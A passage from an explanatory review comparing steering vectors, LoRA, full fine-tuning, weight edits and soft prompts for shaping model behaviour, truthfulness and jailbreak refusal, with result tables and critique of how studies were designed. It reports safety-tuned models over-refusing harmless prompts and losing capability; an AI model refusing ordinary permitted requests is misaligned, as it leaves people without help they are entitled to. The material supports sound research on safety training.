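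Five of the eleven measures, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, use only the probabilities a model assigns to prewritten answers, so the combined figure may understate how much steering and fine-tuning damage the answers a model writes itself.

LoRA's effect carried over well to other languages. When the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, it kept 92% of its overall gain in the 2B model and 94% in the 9B model. The plain vector kept 46% and 88%, and full fine-tuning kept 68% and 83%. A-PSR kept 96% in the 9B model, slightly more than LoRA.

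### SKOP against LoRA

Some comparisons favour steering. *Don't Lose Focus* compares LoRA with eight steering methods, including SKOP, which removes the part of a vector that draws attention away from important tokens. The table gives some results for Llama 3.1 8B. Behaviour is the average rating for power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility, and capability is the average accuracy on IFBench, ARC, HellaSwag and GSM8K.

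| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Behaviour (1 to 4) | TruthfulQA (true\*informative) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.83 | 46.1% | 59.6% |
| LoRA | 2.29 | 55.4% | 34.2% |
| CAA | 2.46 | 76.8% | 20.3% |
| Query steering | 2.61 | 66.1% | 26.6% |
| SADI | 2.43 | 75.9% | 45.4% |
| SKOP | 2.60 | 65.9% | 55.5% |

SKOP changed the target behaviours more than LoRA did and lowered capability by only 4 points, compared with 25 for LoRA. SADI, which adapts the steering to each input, also beat LoRA on all three measures. But four of the eight steering methods, including CAA and query steering, lowered capability more than LoRA did, and the same four did so in Gemma 9B.

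In a further experiment, again on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers aimed to improve truthfulness and varied the number of examples they used to build the vectors or train LoRA. With every number of examples they tested, SKOP made the model more truthful than LoRA did and preserved more capability. LoRA's capability scores fell steadily as it got more data.

LoRA did surprisingly poorly here, and the experiment's design may partly explain why. The add-on changed only the query and key matrices, so it could not directly change what information the attention heads pass on, or anything in the rest of each layer. SKOP also used 4,000 examples of ordinary tasks to identify which attention patterns to protect, while the LoRA training had no comparable protection. The researchers say they did not intend the experiment as an exhaustive comparison with fine-tuning.

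### Turning steering vectors into weight edits

*Steer2Edit* proposes a method that falls between steering and fine-tuning. It computes a steering vector $v$ for each part of each layer and uses it to decide which weights to change, without any training. The edit to an attention head or neuron with weights $W$ is

$$\Delta W = \lambda\,\hat v\,\hat k^{\top} \qquad\text{with}\qquad \lambda = \operatorname{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g|-\tau,\,0)}{\delta}$$

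Here $\hat v$ is the steering direction scaled to length one, and $\hat k$ is the input pattern that makes this component push most strongly along $\hat v$. The number $g$, from −1 to 1, measures how closely the component's average output already points along $v$. The developer's settings determine the threshold $\tau$ and the scale $\delta$.

Suppose both are 0.2. A component with $g = 0.1$ is below the threshold, so it stays unchanged. One with $g = 0.3$ gets an edit of strength 0.5, which strengthens its contribution to the behaviour. One with $g = -0.3$ gets an edit of −0.5, which weakens its opposition to the behaviour. Most components hardly affect the behaviour, so they can stay unchanged.

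The researchers compared these edits with full fine-tuning and a very small LoRA add-on of rank 1, both trained on the good examples from the data behind the steering vectors. Full fine-tuning for safety made Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B refuse more jailbreaks, but their accuracy on maths, programming and commonsense questions fell sharply, especially Mistral's. The researchers attribute the drop to over-refusal. Fine-tuning for truthfulness brought modest gains but noticeably reduced capability. The rank-1 LoRA add-on had almost no effect in either case.

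Plain steering did not beat full fine-tuning here. According to the researchers, the balance between the intended effect and capability was similar for both, and the weight edits did better than either. In the safety tests, for example, they compared edits and steering on jailbreaks and on the harder subset of OR-Bench:

| Version of Llama 2 7B Chat | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts refused |
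|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.9% | 60.1% |
| Steered, strength 0.5 | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| Steered, strength 1.5 | 80.1% | 76.0% |
| Edited | 88.1% | 66.4% |

The edited model refused jailbreaks at a rate 28 percentage points higher than the steered model, with nearly the same over-refusal rate. This comparison did not include the fine-tuned models, so there is no over-refusal rate to support the explanation for their lost accuracy.

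The edits also lowered average accuracy on the three capability tests from 35.5% to 28.0%. In Llama 2 70B, the edits raised refusals of jailbreaks from 66.6% to 97.0%, but lowered average accuracy from 51.8% to 35.7%. Steering the same model at strength 1 raised refusals only to 78.9%, but left accuracy higher, at 48.1%. Which method is better depends on how much capability a developer is willing to give up for more refusals.

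### Why the verdicts differ

The amount of data can reverse the ranking. Yang and colleagues also trained each method with only 24 examples per concept. The table shows how much each method raised the overall score above the original model's.

| Method | 2B, 24 examples | 2B, 144 examples | 9B, 24 examples | 9B, 144 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.79 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| A-PSR | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.18 |
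| LoRA | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| Average difference | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

In the 9B model, LoRA gained twice as much as the plain vector with 144 examples but less than half as much with 24. The two tests differed slightly, but that can't explain LoRA's large drop, because prompting, which doesn't use the examples, scored almost the same on both. The ranking did not reverse in the 2B model.

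Small datasets may also have hurt fine-tuning in other studies. When inference-time intervention beat fine-tuning on TruthfulQA, the fine-tuning used only about 41 questions. *Steer2Edit* had 408 answers in its truthfulness data for Llama 3 8B, of which a judge model labelled 277 true, so full fine-tuning adjusted eight billion weights using at most a few hundred examples.

The content of the training examples also matters. A model trained only on refusals gets no reward for answering harmless requests, so over-refusal is unsurprising. DPO did better than steering in tests by Stickland and colleagues, where the training data also included ordinary conversation.

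LoRA setups also differed greatly between studies. Yang and colleagues used add-ons of rank 4 in four layers, *Don't Lose Focus* used rank 16 on queries and keys in every layer, and *Steer2Edit* used rank 1 on most of the weight matrices. Researchers also put more effort into tuning some methods than others. In SteerScope, many of the steering methods had 14 possible strengths, while LoRA had one fixed setting. In both SteerScope and AxBench, LoRA did worse in the larger Gemma model than in the smaller one, although prompting did better in the larger model. One possible reason is LoRA's learning rate, which in SteerScope was more than five times as high for the larger model, although larger models usually need lower rates.

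Researchers have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. The findings that SKOP beat LoRA, AlphaSteer beat refusal training, and RAHF beat DPO and PPO all come from the researchers who proposed the winning method. AxBench is more convincing in this respect, because Wu and colleagues reported that prompting and LoRA beat their own steering method.

Comparisons can also mislead when the methods don't have equal effects. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength that gave the best overall score, which penalises damage to the text. *Don't Lose Focus*, which set no limit on such damage, makes CAA look especially damaging next to LoRA, but CAA also had a larger effect. A weaker vector might have matched LoRA's effect with less loss of capability. Testing this would require reducing CAA's strength until the two effects were equal and then comparing capability.

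The last difference is that AxBench and SteerScope reward a model for mentioning a topic, even where it doesn't belong. The training examples were generated with instructions to write answers related to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". Some loss of relevance is therefore part of the task. The topic should also appear in every answer, so the method doesn't need to distinguish between prompts.

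Prompting's lead on topics may not carry over to safety, where a model has to refuse some requests and answer others, and the person making the request may be trying to get around its safeguards. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, strong steering made Phi-3 Mini refuse far more unsafe prompts than safety instructions did, but it also reduced the model's capabilities much more.

A trained prompt may work better for safety than steering or fine-tuning. Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, compared LoRA, steering vectors and soft prompts, which are learned vectors placed before the user's tokens. They trained all three to imitate a model paired with a second model that replaces its unsafe answers with refusals, so the training rewarded leaving safe answers unchanged as well as replacing unsafe ones. On harmful requests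 to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, soft prompts gave safer results than either alternative at a range of learning rates. They limited the LoRA add-on to the same number of trainable values as the soft prompt, so a larger add-on might have done better.
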